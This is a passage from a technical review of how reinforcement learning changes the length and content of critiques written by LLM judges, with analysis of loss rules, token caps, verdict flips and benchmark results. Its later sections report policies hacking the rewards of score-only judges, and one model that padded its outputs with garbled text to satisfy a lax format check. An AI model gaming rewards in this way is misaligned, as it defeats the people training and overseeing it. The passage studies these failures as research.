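Schwab derived an exact expression for the expected update in a close relative of GRPO, which samples one attempt at each question and compares its reward with the average over the whole batch. With division by length, this update has two parts. The first is the ordinary push toward higher accuracy, multiplied by the average of 1/length. The second raises the covariance between correctness and 1/length, so it makes short outputs right more often and long outputs wrong more often.

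A judge can follow the second push only if it has some sense of when it is likely to be wrong. If it does, its critiques might become longer on hard pairs and shorter on easy ones, which the average length over all pairs would not show.

Dividing by length can also harm accuracy. In Schwab's example, a model has three possible outputs: a 100-step failure with probability 10%, a one-step success with probability 10%, and a 100-step success with probability 80%. The division favors the one-step success so strongly that it gains probability partly at the expense of the 100-step success, and the probability of failure rises too. With these starting probabilities, failure becomes more likely only if the short success is more than about 33 times shorter than the other outputs, so the problem may be uncommon in judges. In a separate simulation, training with the division lost reward at first, then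 recovered and overtook training without it.

The underlying problem is that a training rule can't, in general, both follow the exact gradient of expected accuracy and give every output the same total pull. The exact gradient adds up the contributions of all the tokens in an output without dividing by their number, so long outputs exert more total pull than short ones, as in the second and third rows of the table. Equalizing the pull requires a divisor that varies with length, and that changes the gradient. Ding and colleagues (2026), whose work Schwab cites, study when a correct gradient and neutrality toward length are compatible for different classes of model. Schwab adds that a biased update can still improve accuracy, so dividing by length isn't necessarily a mistake.

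#### The opposite diagnosis

Other researchers blame pooled averaging, the rule in the table's last row. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in practice, argues that this rule gives long answers more influence, and recommends dividing by each answer's length when answers get longer but not more accurate. It also credits Dr. GRPO with correcting this problem, which is hard to reconcile with the guide's recommendation because Dr. GRPO removes the division.

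*Ring-Zero* (2026), an account of training a trillion-parameter model, also attributes growth in length to a token-level loss, which it says gives longer outputs more credit. Responses kept getting longer as training continued, regardless of the problem's difficulty, a pattern the developers call "length inertia".

Pooled averaging gives long correct outputs more credit, but it also gives long wrong outputs more blame, and the two effects cancel if long and short outputs are right equally often. Pooling divides everything by one common number, so it stays close to the exact gradient of accuracy. The free-token argument then applies almost unchanged, and a small accuracy advantage for longer outputs would be enough to produce Ring-Zero's steady growth without a separate bias toward length.

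The choice of algorithm seems to matter, since Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that length changes in significantly different ways across algorithms that use checkable rewards.

#### Which judges divide by length

The objective in the RM-R1 paper divides by each critique's length, but the one Hong and colleagues print for Think-RM does not. Think-RM is a judge that first imitates long example critiques and then trains with a reward for accuracy alone. Its printed loss compares the probability of the whole critique and verdict before and after the update, multiplies by the advantage and averages over the group. Li and colleagues also print a GRPO objective without the division, for mathematics and other tasks.

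*What Broke & Why* points out that implementing a loss function involves choices that don't appear in its equation, so the equation is weak evidence of what a program did. The code for the J1 and RM-R1 runs would show which rule each one used. Until someone trains the same judge under both rules, there is little reason to think division by length explains why JudgeLRM's or RM-R1's critiques grew.

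### Forces that shorten critiques

The token cap acts against the free-token effect, because a critique cut off before its verdict gets no reward for correctness. In the example where long critiques are 72% accurate and short ones 70%, if a share c of the long critiques are cut off, their effective accuracy falls to 0.72(1 − c). This drops below 0.70 once c exceeds about 2.8%, and training then favors the short critiques. When the accuracy advantage is this small, a cap can stop critiques from growing while their average length is still well below it.

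Pi and colleagues' 1,024-token limit for MR. Judge worked similarly, but without a length curve we can't tell how much it shortened the critiques.

A cap has this effect only if unfinished outputs lose their reward. *Ring-Zero* describes an output format that required only an opening tag for the reasoning. The model learned to add endless garbled text after its answer, and length rose quickly while the reward stayed flat. The developers switched to a format that gave credit only to properly terminated outputs. A judge could learn to do the same if the grading program accepted a verdict from an output that never ended.

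The KL term, which penalizes drift from the starting model, is another restraint. It matters most when every critique in a group gets the same reward, because only the penalty then affects the update. For a judge that is right 70% of the time on every pair, this happens in about 8% of groups of seven critiques. At 90% accuracy it happens in about 48%, so the penalty has more influence as the judge improves.

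Reinforcement learning can even shorten outputs far below their starting length. When Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO on four olympiad problems that their model never solved, every advantage was zero and the outputs quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They suggest that short outputs are penalized less. A judge's critiques probably wouldn't shrink this way on hard pairs, because guessing gets some verdicts right and others wrong.

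Correctness rewards can also shorten reasoning, and the clearest example comes from Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026). In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, they trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts audio, on about 40,000 questions about sound clips. With plain GRPO, which rewarded only correct answers and the right format, the reasoning shrank almost to nothing, while accuracy rose from 65.2% to 75.2% on one benchmark and from 56.7% to 62.2% on another.

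Many audio questions depend on hearing the clip correctly, and further writing may add little or introduce errors. In the free-token equation, the accuracy gap between long and short outputs would then be zero or negative. Adding a reward for meeting detailed criteria in the reasoning, without a length penalty, made the outputs grow without limit, because longer reasoning could meet more of the criteria.

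Like these audio models, judges choose from a short list of possible answers. If a judge could identify the better answer on first reading, it would gain little from a long critique, and verdict-only training might shorten its critiques too.

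## What the added text contains

A critique can grow because the judge applies more criteria, works out its own answer to the question, compares the two answers more closely, restates earlier points, or re-checks a verdict it has already reached. The first three can add evidence that changes the verdict. Restating points adds no evidence, and re-checking is redundant when the verdict stays the same. A plot of critique length over training doesn't show which kind of text was added, because a paragraph about a new error may have as many tokens as one that repeats a complaint.

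### What trained judges write

Whitehouse and colleagues observed four behaviors in J1's critiques: outlining criteria, writing a reference answer, comparing the answers, and re-evaluating whether an answer is correct. They illustrate these behaviors with excerpts but give no counts. J1's prompt asks for the first three, so only re-evaluation appeared without instruction. An untrained model would probably do the first three given the same prompt.

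Richer critiques did not clearly improve J1's verdicts. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter judge with instructions to write an evaluation plan and then carry it out. The default prompt tended to produce more of the four habits, but it was more accurate only on RM-Bench, where it scored 73.4% against 71.8%. On JudgeBench it scored 42.0% against 44.3%.

J1 also tested an entropy bonus, which encourages a model to explore by rewarding it for spreading its probability over more possible next words. With the bonus, the critiques became longer and more repetitive, and accuracy fell on all six benchmark measures. On RewardBench it fell from 85.7% to 84.1%.

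*JudgeLRM* labels passages in its 7-billion-parameter judge's critique of the two answers about US history, with labels that include verification, double-checking, error identification and decision justification. The passage that corrects the founding date is labelled as verification and double-checking, and it found a real error. But the judge had already written, in the second of its five paragraphs, that the second answer's accuracy and relevance were "significantly higher". The last two paragraphs mostly repeat that this answer lists specific events. The labels don't show which passages affected the verdict.

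Chen and colleagues also print two critiques that the 3-billion-parameter judge wrote about the ex-boyfriend question, one from step 500 and one from the end of training. The first has about 300 words and the second about 330, so on this question the form changed more than the length. The later critique rates each answer on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, compares the two, and tries out scores of 6 and 3 before settling on 7 and 3. It also mentions the second answer's advertising or irrelevant content six times. Its wording is very close to DeepSeek-R1's critique of the same pair (both call relationship advice "tricky" and possibly harmful), so it is hard to know how much of its form came from the verdict reward.

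DeepSeek-R1, used as a judge without being trained for the job, gives an example of redundant re-checking. A user asks whether people can have high blood pressure without symptoms. One answer explains that they can, while the other contains only a follow-up question. DeepSeek-R1 identifies that the follow-up question isn't an answer, then checks whether the text belongs to the user's message, re-reads the layout and reaches the same conclusion. It then writes "But wait, maybe I'm misinterpreting" and goes through the layout again. It scores the answers 7 and 2, and the re-reading doesn't seem to have changed which one won.

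*Reward Reasoning Model* has the most systematic comparison, between the critiques of the 32-billion-parameter RRM and those of the model it started from. The comparison uses keywords such as "wait" and "alternatively", sorted into four patterns. After training, the share of critiques that checked earlier steps rose from 52.8% to 63.3%. The share that switched perspective or strategy rose from 33.7% to 40.6%, and the share that compared options rose from 85.3% to 89.8%. The share that broke the problem into parts fell from 16.9% to 8.4%.

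These figures are the shares of critiques that contain each pattern at least once, so a critique with one "wait" counts the same as one with ten. Longer critiques are also more likely to contain any given keyword. But length alone can't explain why breakdown became less common, so training probably changed what RRM writes as well as how much.

Two published excerpts show these patterns. In one, RRM compares two pieces of code and twice writes that it may be missing something. It then chooses one partly because its prompt forbids saying that neither answer is good. In the other, the user's instruction could mean either exponentiation or multiplication. RRM first favors the answer that assumed exponentiation, then writes "But wait", reconsiders and picks the other. The untrained model chooses the exponentiation answer and does not reconsider. The paper presents RRM's final verdict as more accurate,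 which would mean the reconsideration helped.

### Breadth and depth critiques

In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled what kind of text their judges learned from, whereas keyword counts only describe what a judge wrote. They argue that developers have mostly made critiques longer without asking which kinds of reasoning help on which tasks.

Each critique in their system, Mix-GRM, is made up of units. Each unit contains a principle, such as accuracy or clarity, a judgment of both answers by that principle, and a verdict on which answer wins on that point. A breadth critique covers more principles. To make one, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 write two separate critiques of the same pair, merge them and remove the duplicates. A depth critique covers fewer principles, usually three at most. To make one, they had DeepSeek-V3 solve the user's problem first, then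 judge the answers against its solution.

Two of their cases show what each kind of critique can miss. In the first, a user asks in Japanese whether Afghanistan is a puppet of Pakistan, and gets a detailed answer in English and another answer in Japanese. The breadth critique includes a principle about matching the user's language and correctly picks the Japanese answer. The depth critique works through the history and picks the English one. The second case is a chemistry question. One answer correctly chooses the reaction of zinc with silver nitrate, and the other wrongly claims that magnesium displaces potassium. The depth critique solves the problem and picks the right answer, while the breadth critique picks the wrong one because it discusses every option.

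The judges all started from Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. They first learned to imitate 9,000 example critiques, then trained with reinforcement learning on 21,000 pairs, with a reward that depended only on the verdict. The baseline learned from unstructured critiques, a second version only from breadth critiques, and a third only from depth critiques. The mixed version learned from breadth critiques on preference tasks, such as open-ended chat, and from depth critiques on correctness tasks, such as mathematics and code.

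The table gives average critique lengths in tokens and accuracy after reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues' token counts leave out the baseline.

| Version | Example critiques | During reinforcement learning | At test | Preference accuracy | Correctness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | – | – | 68.9% | 76.4% |
| Breadth only | 711 | 830 | 824 | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| Depth only | 624 | 682 | 702 | 71.0% | 77.7% |
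| Mix | 648 | 725 | 731 | 72.6% | 78.7% |

DeepSeek-V3 wrote the example critiques counted in the first token column, while the judge wrote the outputs counted in the second, during reinforcement learning. The rise between the columns (17% for breadth, 9% for depth and 12% for the mix) may therefore differ from the growth during reinforcement learning, because the judge may already have been writing more or less than its examples when that stage began. Measuring the growth would require the judge's own critiques of the same questions from just before and just after reinforcement learning.

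Zhang and colleagues compared the structure of the mixed judge's critiques at those two points and describe increases in four measures, including principles per critique and tokens per judgment. Reinforcement learning therefore probably lengthened the critiques, though the size of the increase can't be determined from the token counts.

The researchers also checked how often the mixed judge used the kind of critique it had learned for each kind of task. They identified the kind from features such as the number of principles and certain trigger phrases. The judge used the matching kind on 73% of test questions after imitating the examples and on 95% after reinforcement learning, although the reward took no account of structure. The researchers attribute the increase to the judge learning which kind of critique led to correct verdicts on each task.

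The accuracy figures support this explanation for correctness tasks, where the depth-only judge beat the breadth-only judge by 6.2 percentage points. On preference tasks both scored 71.0%, so it is less clear why a verdict reward would push the judge toward breadth there. Reinforcement learning may only have made the judge more consistent in a pattern it had already learned from the examples. Training another judge on the opposite pairing, with depth for preference and breadth for correctness, would help test this. If the reward selects the better structure, that judge should switch to depth on correctness tasks.

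The breadth-only judge is the best evidence here that added text can fail to help. At test its critiques were 122 tokens longer than the depth-only judge's, yet it was no more accurate on preference tasks and much less accurate on correctness tasks. On RewardBench's mathematics questions it scored 69.3%, against 89.0% for the depth-only judge. On correctness it was also 4.9 points behind the baseline when both had been through reinforcement learning. The paper's table shows a drop of only 0.7 points because it compares the judge after reinforcement learning with the baseline before it.

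Extra criteria can help. Breadth critiques raised preference accuracy from 68.2% to 69.3% before reinforcement learning, and accuracy improved as the researchers merged more critiques, from one up to four. But keeping only the ten most common principles worked better than keeping all of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rarer ones added noise.

They conclude more broadly that the structure of a critique matters more than its length. The comparison between breadth and depth supports this, since the shorter critiques did at least as well on both kinds of task. The comparison with the baseline is weaker evidence, because the breadth and depth examples each took about two passes of reasoning to produce and so were probably longer than the baseline's ordinary critiques. Some of the mixed judge's advantage over the baseline could therefore come from length.

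### Finding where the verdict settles

Reading a critique can suggest that its last paragraphs were unnecessary. To test this, a researcher can cut the finished critique at successive points, such as every 20 tokens, and add a short phrase at each cut that makes the judge give a verdict immediately. The settling point is the earliest cut after which the forced verdict never changes.

Suppose a critique has 600 tokens. The forced verdicts switch between the two answers until token 220, then all match the final verdict. The remaining 380 tokens, or 63% of the critique, come after the verdict has settled.

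Wei and colleagues used a similar procedure on mathematics models, for outputs that reach a correct answer. Starting at k\*, the first sentence with an extractable correct answer, they tried adding the words "Final Answer" after each successive sentence until the model finished with the same correct answer. They did not simply cut each output at k\* because that sentence might be part of an unfinished calculation. The procedure produced a usable shorter version for 87.2% of the outputs sampled during training.

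Cutting the text short and forcing an answer requires more care with a judge, which can give a verdict before writing anything. A judge that guesses at the first cut will match its final verdict about half the time, so its verdict may appear to settle at once even though the critique helped determine it. Recording the probability of each verdict would help detect this. If the probability of the final choice rises from 55% to 95% after the verdict appears to settle, the later text was still affecting the judge's confidence. The phrase that forces the verdict could also influence it, so researchers should vary the wording.

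Even text after the settling point in a critique may be worth having. A judge can't know in advance which of its verdicts a second look would overturn, so it may have to re-check many correct verdicts to catch a few wrong ones. Whether re-checking is worthwhile depends on its effect across many critiques.

### Counting flips

A flip is a change of verdict between an early cut and the end of the critique. Flips from wrong to right raise accuracy and flips from right to wrong lower it, so both need counting.

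In another invented example, a judge writes 1,000 critiques of 600 tokens each, and forcing a verdict at token 220 gives the right answer in 700 of them. By the end of the critiques, 40 wrong verdicts have become right and 25 right verdicts have become wrong, which brings the total to 715, a gain of 1.5 percentage points. The judge wrote 380,000 extra tokens, or about 25,000 for each additional correct verdict.

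The net gain in accuracy doesn't show how many verdicts the later text changes. Accuracy stays the same whether 2 verdicts in 1,000 flip in each direction or 40 do. If only 2 flip each way, the later text is almost entirely redundant, and stopping early would save tokens at little risk. If 40 flip each way, the later text has a large effect that happens to cancel out, and a judge that kept the good flips and avoided the bad ones would gain 4 points.

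*Reward Reasoning Model* reports the closest test on judges. It limited how many tokens its RRM judges could spend on thinking, cut off any critique that reached the limit, and allowed a few more tokens for the verdict. On RewardBench, accuracy rose with the limit for judges of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Raising the limit must therefore have changed more verdicts from wrong to right than from right to wrong, but an accuracy curve shows only the difference between the two counts. It also doesn't show how many critiques had settled on a verdict well before the limit.

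Whitehouse and colleagues use the term "verdict flip" differently, to mean a judge changing its verdict when the two answers swap places. The 8-billion-parameter J1 did this on 36.8% of the PPE pairs with checkable answers. This rate measures sensitivity to answer order, and two critiques can reach different verdicts even if the verdict never changes within either one.

### Answers that drift

*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed count of changes within an output, using mathematics problems. It defines answer drift as reaching the correct answer and then finishing with a wrong one. The researchers find intermediate answers by searching for boxed answers and phrases such as "the answer is". These checkpoints divide each output into segments, and comparing each checkpoint with the known solution shows whether a segment moved toward the correct answer or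 away from it.

Their main analysis covers 960 outputs from a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model, 32 for each of the 30 AIME 2024 competition problems. Accuracy fell steadily as outputs got longer. To check whether length alone explained this, the researchers sorted the outputs into five groups by length and compared correct and incorrect ones within each group. In the shortest group, incorrect outputs recomputed numbers already worked out 14.6 times per 100 words, against 4.9 for correct ones. In the next group the rates were 9.9 and 5.2. The gap disappeared only among the longest outputs.

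The kind of added text differed between right and wrong outputs of similar length. This doesn't show that recomputation caused the errors, because a model may recompute more when a problem is too hard for it, and the length groups mix problems of different difficulty.

They also found that hedging phrases such as "wait" and "hmm" appeared at nearly the same rate in correct and incorrect outputs, about once every 200 words. If judges behave similarly, the rise in RRM's use of such words is weak evidence about whether the extra reflection helped. Phrases that signal a change of approach, such as "alternatively", were more than four times as common in incorrect outputs, partly because those outputs were longer.

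Lee and colleagues then changed the training rule. GRPO gives every part of an output the same credit, so when an output reaches the correct answer and then drifts to a wrong one, the reasoning that found the correct answer gets the same negative credit as the text that moved away from it. Their method, DASH, gives positive credit to segments that end at a correct checkpoint and negative credit to those that end at an incorrect one. It also gives less credit each time the output confirms the same correct answer, which discourages redundant checking.

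Adding DASH to GRPO raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 56.95% to 57.48%, and adding it to Dr. GRPO raised accuracy from 58.13% to 59.45%. The Dr. GRPO outputs were almost the same length with and without DASH, so the gain came from a change in what the model wrote. With DASH, it hedged 14% less and abandoned its approach 41% less often. But the improvement is small and uneven, and on AIME 2025 adding DASH to Dr. GRPO lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 47.5%.

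Applying this method to judges would require checkpoints, and critiques often contain no verdict until the end. Some contain usable checkpoints, like the draft scores of 6 and 3 that JudgeLRM-3B wrote before its final 7 and 3. Where a critique has none, the judge could be forced to give a verdict at every cut, but training would then take more compute. With only two possible verdicts, many segments would also get credit because the verdict happened to move toward the right answer.

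## Whether longer critiques give better verdicts

Researchers have tested several ways of changing critique length to see whether longer critiques improve verdicts. They have rewarded longer critiques, encouraged more varied writing, raised the token cap and removed the critique altogether. The results conflict, partly because most of these experiments changed more than length and partly because many of the differences are small.

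### How large a difference has to be

If a judge is right on 78% of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of that figure is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, so another 1,000 pairs of the same kind would usually give a result between 75.5% and 80.5%. The gap in accuracy between two such judges has a standard error of about 1.9 points if their mistakes are unrelated.

Two judges tested on the same pairs tend to get the same ones wrong, which makes the comparison between them more precise. If exactly one judge is right on 100 of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the gap in accuracy is about 1 percentage point. This calculation needs both judges' verdicts on every pair, but published tables usually give only totals.

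These figures account only for chance in which pairs are in the test. Two training runs with identical settings can also produce different judges, and J1 gives a rough idea of how much they differ.

### J1's entropy bonus

The entropy bonus, which lengthened J1's critiques, lowered accuracy on all six measures. For comparison, Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge with a reward of −1 instead of 0 for a wrong verdict, a change that should make no difference under GRPO. The table shows how many percentage points each change moved the accuracy of the standard 8-billion-parameter judge. FollowBenchEval, the smallest test set, checks whether a judge notices that an answer has broken an explicit instruction, such as a word limit.

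| Test set | Pairs | Standard J1 | With entropy bonus | With −1 for wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preferences | 10,200 | 60.3% | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 12,700 | 59.2% | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| RM-Bench | about 4,000 | 73.4% | −1.7 | −2.6 |
| RewardBench | about 3,000 | 85.7% | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 42.0% | −2.6 | +2.9 |
| FollowBenchEval | 205 | 48.3% | −5.9 | −6.3 |

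With the entropy bonus, the largest drop was on FollowBenchEval, from 48.3% to 42.4%, or about 12 pairs. The change that should have had no effect lowered the score there slightly more, and it also lowered the RM-Bench score more than the bonus did, so neither result is much evidence about the bonus. The drop on RewardBench is better evidence because it is about five times the drop from the other change and nearly two standard errors. The bonus probably did some harm, though less than the FollowBenchEval figure suggests.

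Even if the drop is real, length may not be the cause, because the bonus can damage the reasoning as well as lengthen it. The experiment suggests that extra text from more random writing doesn't help. It is weaker evidence about critiques that grow because longer ones reach the correct verdict more often.

The two reward schemes are equivalent only if an output with no readable verdict gets the same reward as a wrong verdict. J1 samples five critiques for each input. Suppose three are correct, one is wrong and one never reaches a verdict. With a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, the correct critiques get advantages of 0.82 and the other two get −1.22. If the wrong verdict got −1 and the missing one 0, the advantages would be 0.75 for the correct critiques, −1.75 for the wrong one and −0.50 for the unfinished one, so the judge would be penalized less for failing to finish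 than for guessing wrong.

J1's published reward is defined for right and wrong verdicts but not for missing ones. Missing verdicts probably don't explain the gaps, since J1's critiques were far shorter than its length cap and few should have gone unfinished. RM-R1 and RRM give −1 to everything except a correct verdict, including a missing one.

### JudgeLRM's bonus for longer reasoning

In *JudgeLRM*, Chen and colleagues rewarded length directly, adding 0.2 to the reward when the judge's reasoning exceeded 120 tokens and subtracting 1.0 when the output reached the 2,048-token cap. They compared the resulting 7-billion-parameter judge with the standard one on PandaLM.

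| PandaLM measure | Standard reward | With length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human labels | 78.28% | 78.28% |
| Precision | 74.90% | 75.81% |
| Recall | 75.74% | 69.19% |
| F1 | 75.05% | 71.34% |

When verbosity was encouraged, the judge was right on exactly the same share of pairs, but its F1, which combines precision and recall, was lower. Chen and colleagues conclude from this that encouraging verbosity does not benefit judging, but since accuracy did not change, the drop in F1 needs another explanation.

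About 10% of PandaLM's pairs are ties. Agreement counts all pairs equally, but recall here appears to average the judge's success rates on wins, losses and ties, so ties count for a third of it. If wins and losses are equally common, the figures in the table imply that the standard judge got about 68% of ties and 79% of the other pairs right, while the judge trained with the length reward got about 43% of ties and 82% of the others right. In 1,000 pairs, the judge with the length reward would get about 25 fewer ties right and about 25 more wins and losses right.

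That change in how often the judge correctly calls a tie is too large to be explained by the choice of test pairs, but it could come from differences between training runs. For a developer who only needs to know which answer is better, the judge with the length reward may even be slightly more accurate. Chen and colleagues also scored the standard judge without tied pairs, and its F1 rose to 83.47%. The same calculation for the length-reward judge would show whether it became less accurate on pairs that aren't ties.

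The reward was also a weak test of length. A critique of 121 tokens earned the same bonus as one of 1,500, so nothing encouraged the judge to go far beyond the 120-token threshold. If every critique in a group passes the threshold, the bonus cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The bonus is less than 5% of the maximum reward, but it decides the whole update when the verdicts are all equally good and only some critiques pass the threshold. In a group of four with identical scores, a single short critique would get an advantage of −1.73 and the others 0.58 each, the same as if only the short critique's verdict had been wrong.

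Chen and colleagues don't report how long the critiques became, so it isn't clear how much the bonus lengthened them. The experiment is some evidence against a small push toward longer critiques, but it doesn't show whether critiques of 1,500 tokens are better than critiques of 300.

### Raising the token limit

The best evidence that longer critiques help comes from experiments with token limits. In *RM-R1*, Chen and colleagues trained five versions of a judge with caps of 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. All five used the same data, settings and starting model, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each version had the same cap in training and testing, so it could adapt to the limit. Average accuracy on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, clearly improved as the cap rose.

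The starting model had already learned to reason at length, and the RM-R1 judge built from it averaged 1,622 tokens on JudgeBench. Caps of 512 and 1,024 tokens are well below that, so they may have cut off many critiques before the verdict. If 30% of critiques have no verdict and the rest are 80% accurate, the judge scores 56% when missing verdicts count as wrong, but would score 71% if it guessed at random in those cases. A low cap can therefore look very damaging even when the missing text would have added little.

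Training could have taught the judge to finish sooner, since an unfinished critique earns −1, the same as a wrong verdict. But GRPO can only reinforce finishing if at least one of the seven critiques in a group finishes with a correct verdict. If 20% of critiques do so at first, 79% of groups contain one. If only 1% do, 7% of groups contain one. In the other groups, every critique earns −1, so the judge learns nothing about accuracy from them. The judge with the 512-token cap might have learned to write good short critiques or might have learned very little. The share of outputs without a verdict at each cap would help show which happened.

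The cut-off explanation is weakest for the higher caps. A limit of 4,096 tokens is two and a half times the average length of the judge's critiques, so any improvement from raising it to 8,192 would have to come from a minority of very long critiques.

The thinking-limit test in *Reward Reasoning Model* handles missing verdicts better, because a judge that reached the limit got 100 more tokens to state its verdict. The developers chose 100 because the 32-billion-parameter judge's verdicts on RewardBench were all shorter than that, and a larger allowance might have let the judge keep reasoning. RRM's accuracy still rose with the limit, so missing verdicts aren't the only reason low limits reduce accuracy.

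But the developers didn't retrain RRM for each limit, and it had learned to judge with up to 8,192 tokens available. Cutting its thinking short can stop it before it considers the second answer, whereas a judge trained to be brief might cover both answers in the same number of tokens. RM-R1's experiment does let the judge adapt, but it may lose verdicts, a problem RRM's experiment avoids. A convincing test would let the judge adapt, ensure that it gives a verdict, and include a starting model that doesn't already write at length.

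Comparisons between separately trained judges give a rough idea of what such a test might find. The 8-billion-parameter J1, at around 500 tokens, scored 85.7% on RewardBench. RRM-7B scored 82.2% and the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 80.1%, although both could write up to 8,192 tokens. J1's score is somewhat inflated because its developers used RewardBench to choose which version of the model to keep. On PPE's mathematics pairs, RRM-7B scored higher than J1, at 88.0% to 70.0%. The two scored almost the same on PPE's pairs from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, at 66.5% and 65.6%. These judges differ in starting model and training data as well as critique length, but the pattern fits the idea that long critiques help mainly when the judge has to work out an answer.

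### Removing the critique

*Reward Reasoning Model* also includes DirectJudge, a judge that gives its verdict without writing a critique. It uses the same starting models and training data as RRM. The table compares the two on RewardBench's four categories and on PandaLM.

| Test | DirectJudge 7B | RRM 7B | DirectJudge 32B | RRM 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 94.7% |
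| Hard chat | 69.7% | 70.4% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| Safety | 85.5% | 80.7% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Reasoning | 79.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| RewardBench overall | 80.2% | 82.2% | 90.4% | 91.2% |
| PandaLM agreement | 70.3% | 72.9% | 76.7% | 78.8% |

At 32 billion parameters, the critique raised the overall score, a plain average of four categories, by only 0.8 points. It raised the reasoning score by 7.4 points but lowered the hard chat score by 4.0. The reasoning gain is far larger than the noise and appears at both model sizes. DirectJudge made about five times as many mistakes on reasoning pairs as RRM.

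The 4-point loss on hard chat is less certain. It amounts to about 18 of the category's 456 pairs, or 1.6 standard errors if the two judges' mistakes are unrelated. At 7 billion parameters, RRM was slightly ahead on hard chat but lost 4.8 points on safety, where the larger RRM gained 1.2. So the critique had no consistent effect outside reasoning. Mix-GRM's results are similar, in that its depth critiques helped most on correctness tasks.

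Chen and colleagues similarly compared RM-R1, which writes a critique, with a version trained to output only the verdict, using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The benefit of the critique seemed to depend on the benchmark. RM-R1 scored 91.4% against 90.9% for the verdict-only version on RewardBench, 79.1% against 75.4% on RM-Bench, and 73.0% against 65.9% on RMB.

RM-R1, the judge that writes critiques, may do better because it learned more about judging from the stronger models that wrote its example critiques. To check this, Chen and colleagues trained another judge on the examples first and then on verdicts alone. It averaged 77.8% over the three benchmarks, compared with 77.4% for the judge that never saw the examples and 81.2% for RM-R1. The examples alone therefore don't explain RM-R1's lead. Writing critiques may help, but some of the lead may come from reinforcement learning,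 which was the last stage of RM-R1's training but not of the other judge's.

In *JudgeLRM*, Chen and colleagues compare their judge with one they fine-tuned from the same 7-billion-parameter model to imitate GPT-4's judgments, which give the scores first and the explanation after. Text written after the scores can't affect them, so this judge also decides without a critique. It agreed with PandaLM's human labels 73.6% of the time, against 78.3% for JudgeLRM.

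The researchers then split PandaLM's pairs into five categories by topic and estimated what share of each required reasoning to judge, using a rating prompt with a scale of 1 to 10. In office productivity, where 7% of pairs required reasoning, JudgeLRM and the imitating judge had nearly the same F1. In entertainment and media, where 29% did, JudgeLRM's F1 was 4.5 points higher. The gaps in the other three categories fell between these and grew with the share of pairs that required reasoning. The individual gaps are uncertain because each category has only 104 to 195 pairs, and imitation and reinforcement learning differ in more than where the explanation is placed. The trend still matches RRM's.

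These comparisons all test judging with a critique against judging without one, so they don't measure the effect of critiques growing longer during reinforcement learning. A judge could get most of the benefit from the first few hundred tokens of its critique.

### Judges that train other models

All the tests so far score a judge on a fixed set of answers. A judge that supplies training rewards faces a harder task, because the model in training (called the policy) gradually finds answers that the judge overrates, a problem known as reward hacking. A judge can therefore do well on a benchmark and still be easy to exploit.

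Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether critiques make a difference. They used 0-to-9 scores from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, their "gold-standard" judge, as labels for training smaller Qwen3 judges. Some of these judges gave only a score. Others learned to write a critique by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, then were trained with GRPO, using a reward that fell with the square of the error in the score. An output without a valid score earned −1, less than the least accurate valid score would earn. They then used each judge to train several policies and scored the results with gpt-oss-120b.

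The experiment also varied critique length more directly than the others. The researchers ran gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high reasoning effort and trained a separate 8-billion-parameter judge on the reasoning from each effort level. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 100 when two judges always agree.

| Reasoning effort | Average tokens | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b |
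|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.88 |
| Medium | 200 | 85.99 |
| High | 982 | 89.34 |

Longer critiques consistently came with better verdicts, but with diminishing returns. Agreement rose by 6.1 points with the first 157 extra tokens and by 3.4 with the next 781. The comparison slightly favors high effort, because the target labels came from gpt-oss-120b at high effort and the low-effort judge had fewer training examples (125,000, against about 165,000 for the others). A larger model could also compensate for much of the missing critique. A 14-billion-parameter judge that gave only a score reached 87.82, higher than the 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote 200 tokens.

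The differences were much larger once the judges trained policies. With score-only judges, the policy's reward from its own judge climbed towards the maximum of 9, while its score from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. Larger score-only judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. With critique-writing judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policy's score from gpt-oss-120b kept rising. Policies trained with the low-effort judge hacked the reward more severely than those trained with the medium-effort judge, and on average neither group did as well as those trained with the high-effort judge.

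Benchmark agreement did not predict these outcomes. Liu and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter score-only judge written grading criteria for each question, which raised its agreement to 89.72. That was slightly above the best critique-writing judge's 89.34, but the policies trained with the score-only judge still hacked the reward.

Some judges skipped the imitation stage and learned through GRPO alone, with rewards only for their verdicts. At 4 billion parameters, such a judge was almost as accurate as one that had imitated gpt-oss-120b (85.10 against 85.94). At 8 billion the gap was wider (85.99 against 89.34). But policies trained with either GRPO-only judge hacked the reward, much like policies trained with score-only judges. The GRPO-only judges did write critiques, so the protection against reward hacking seems to come from what the critique contains, and verdict rewards alone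 did not produce that content.

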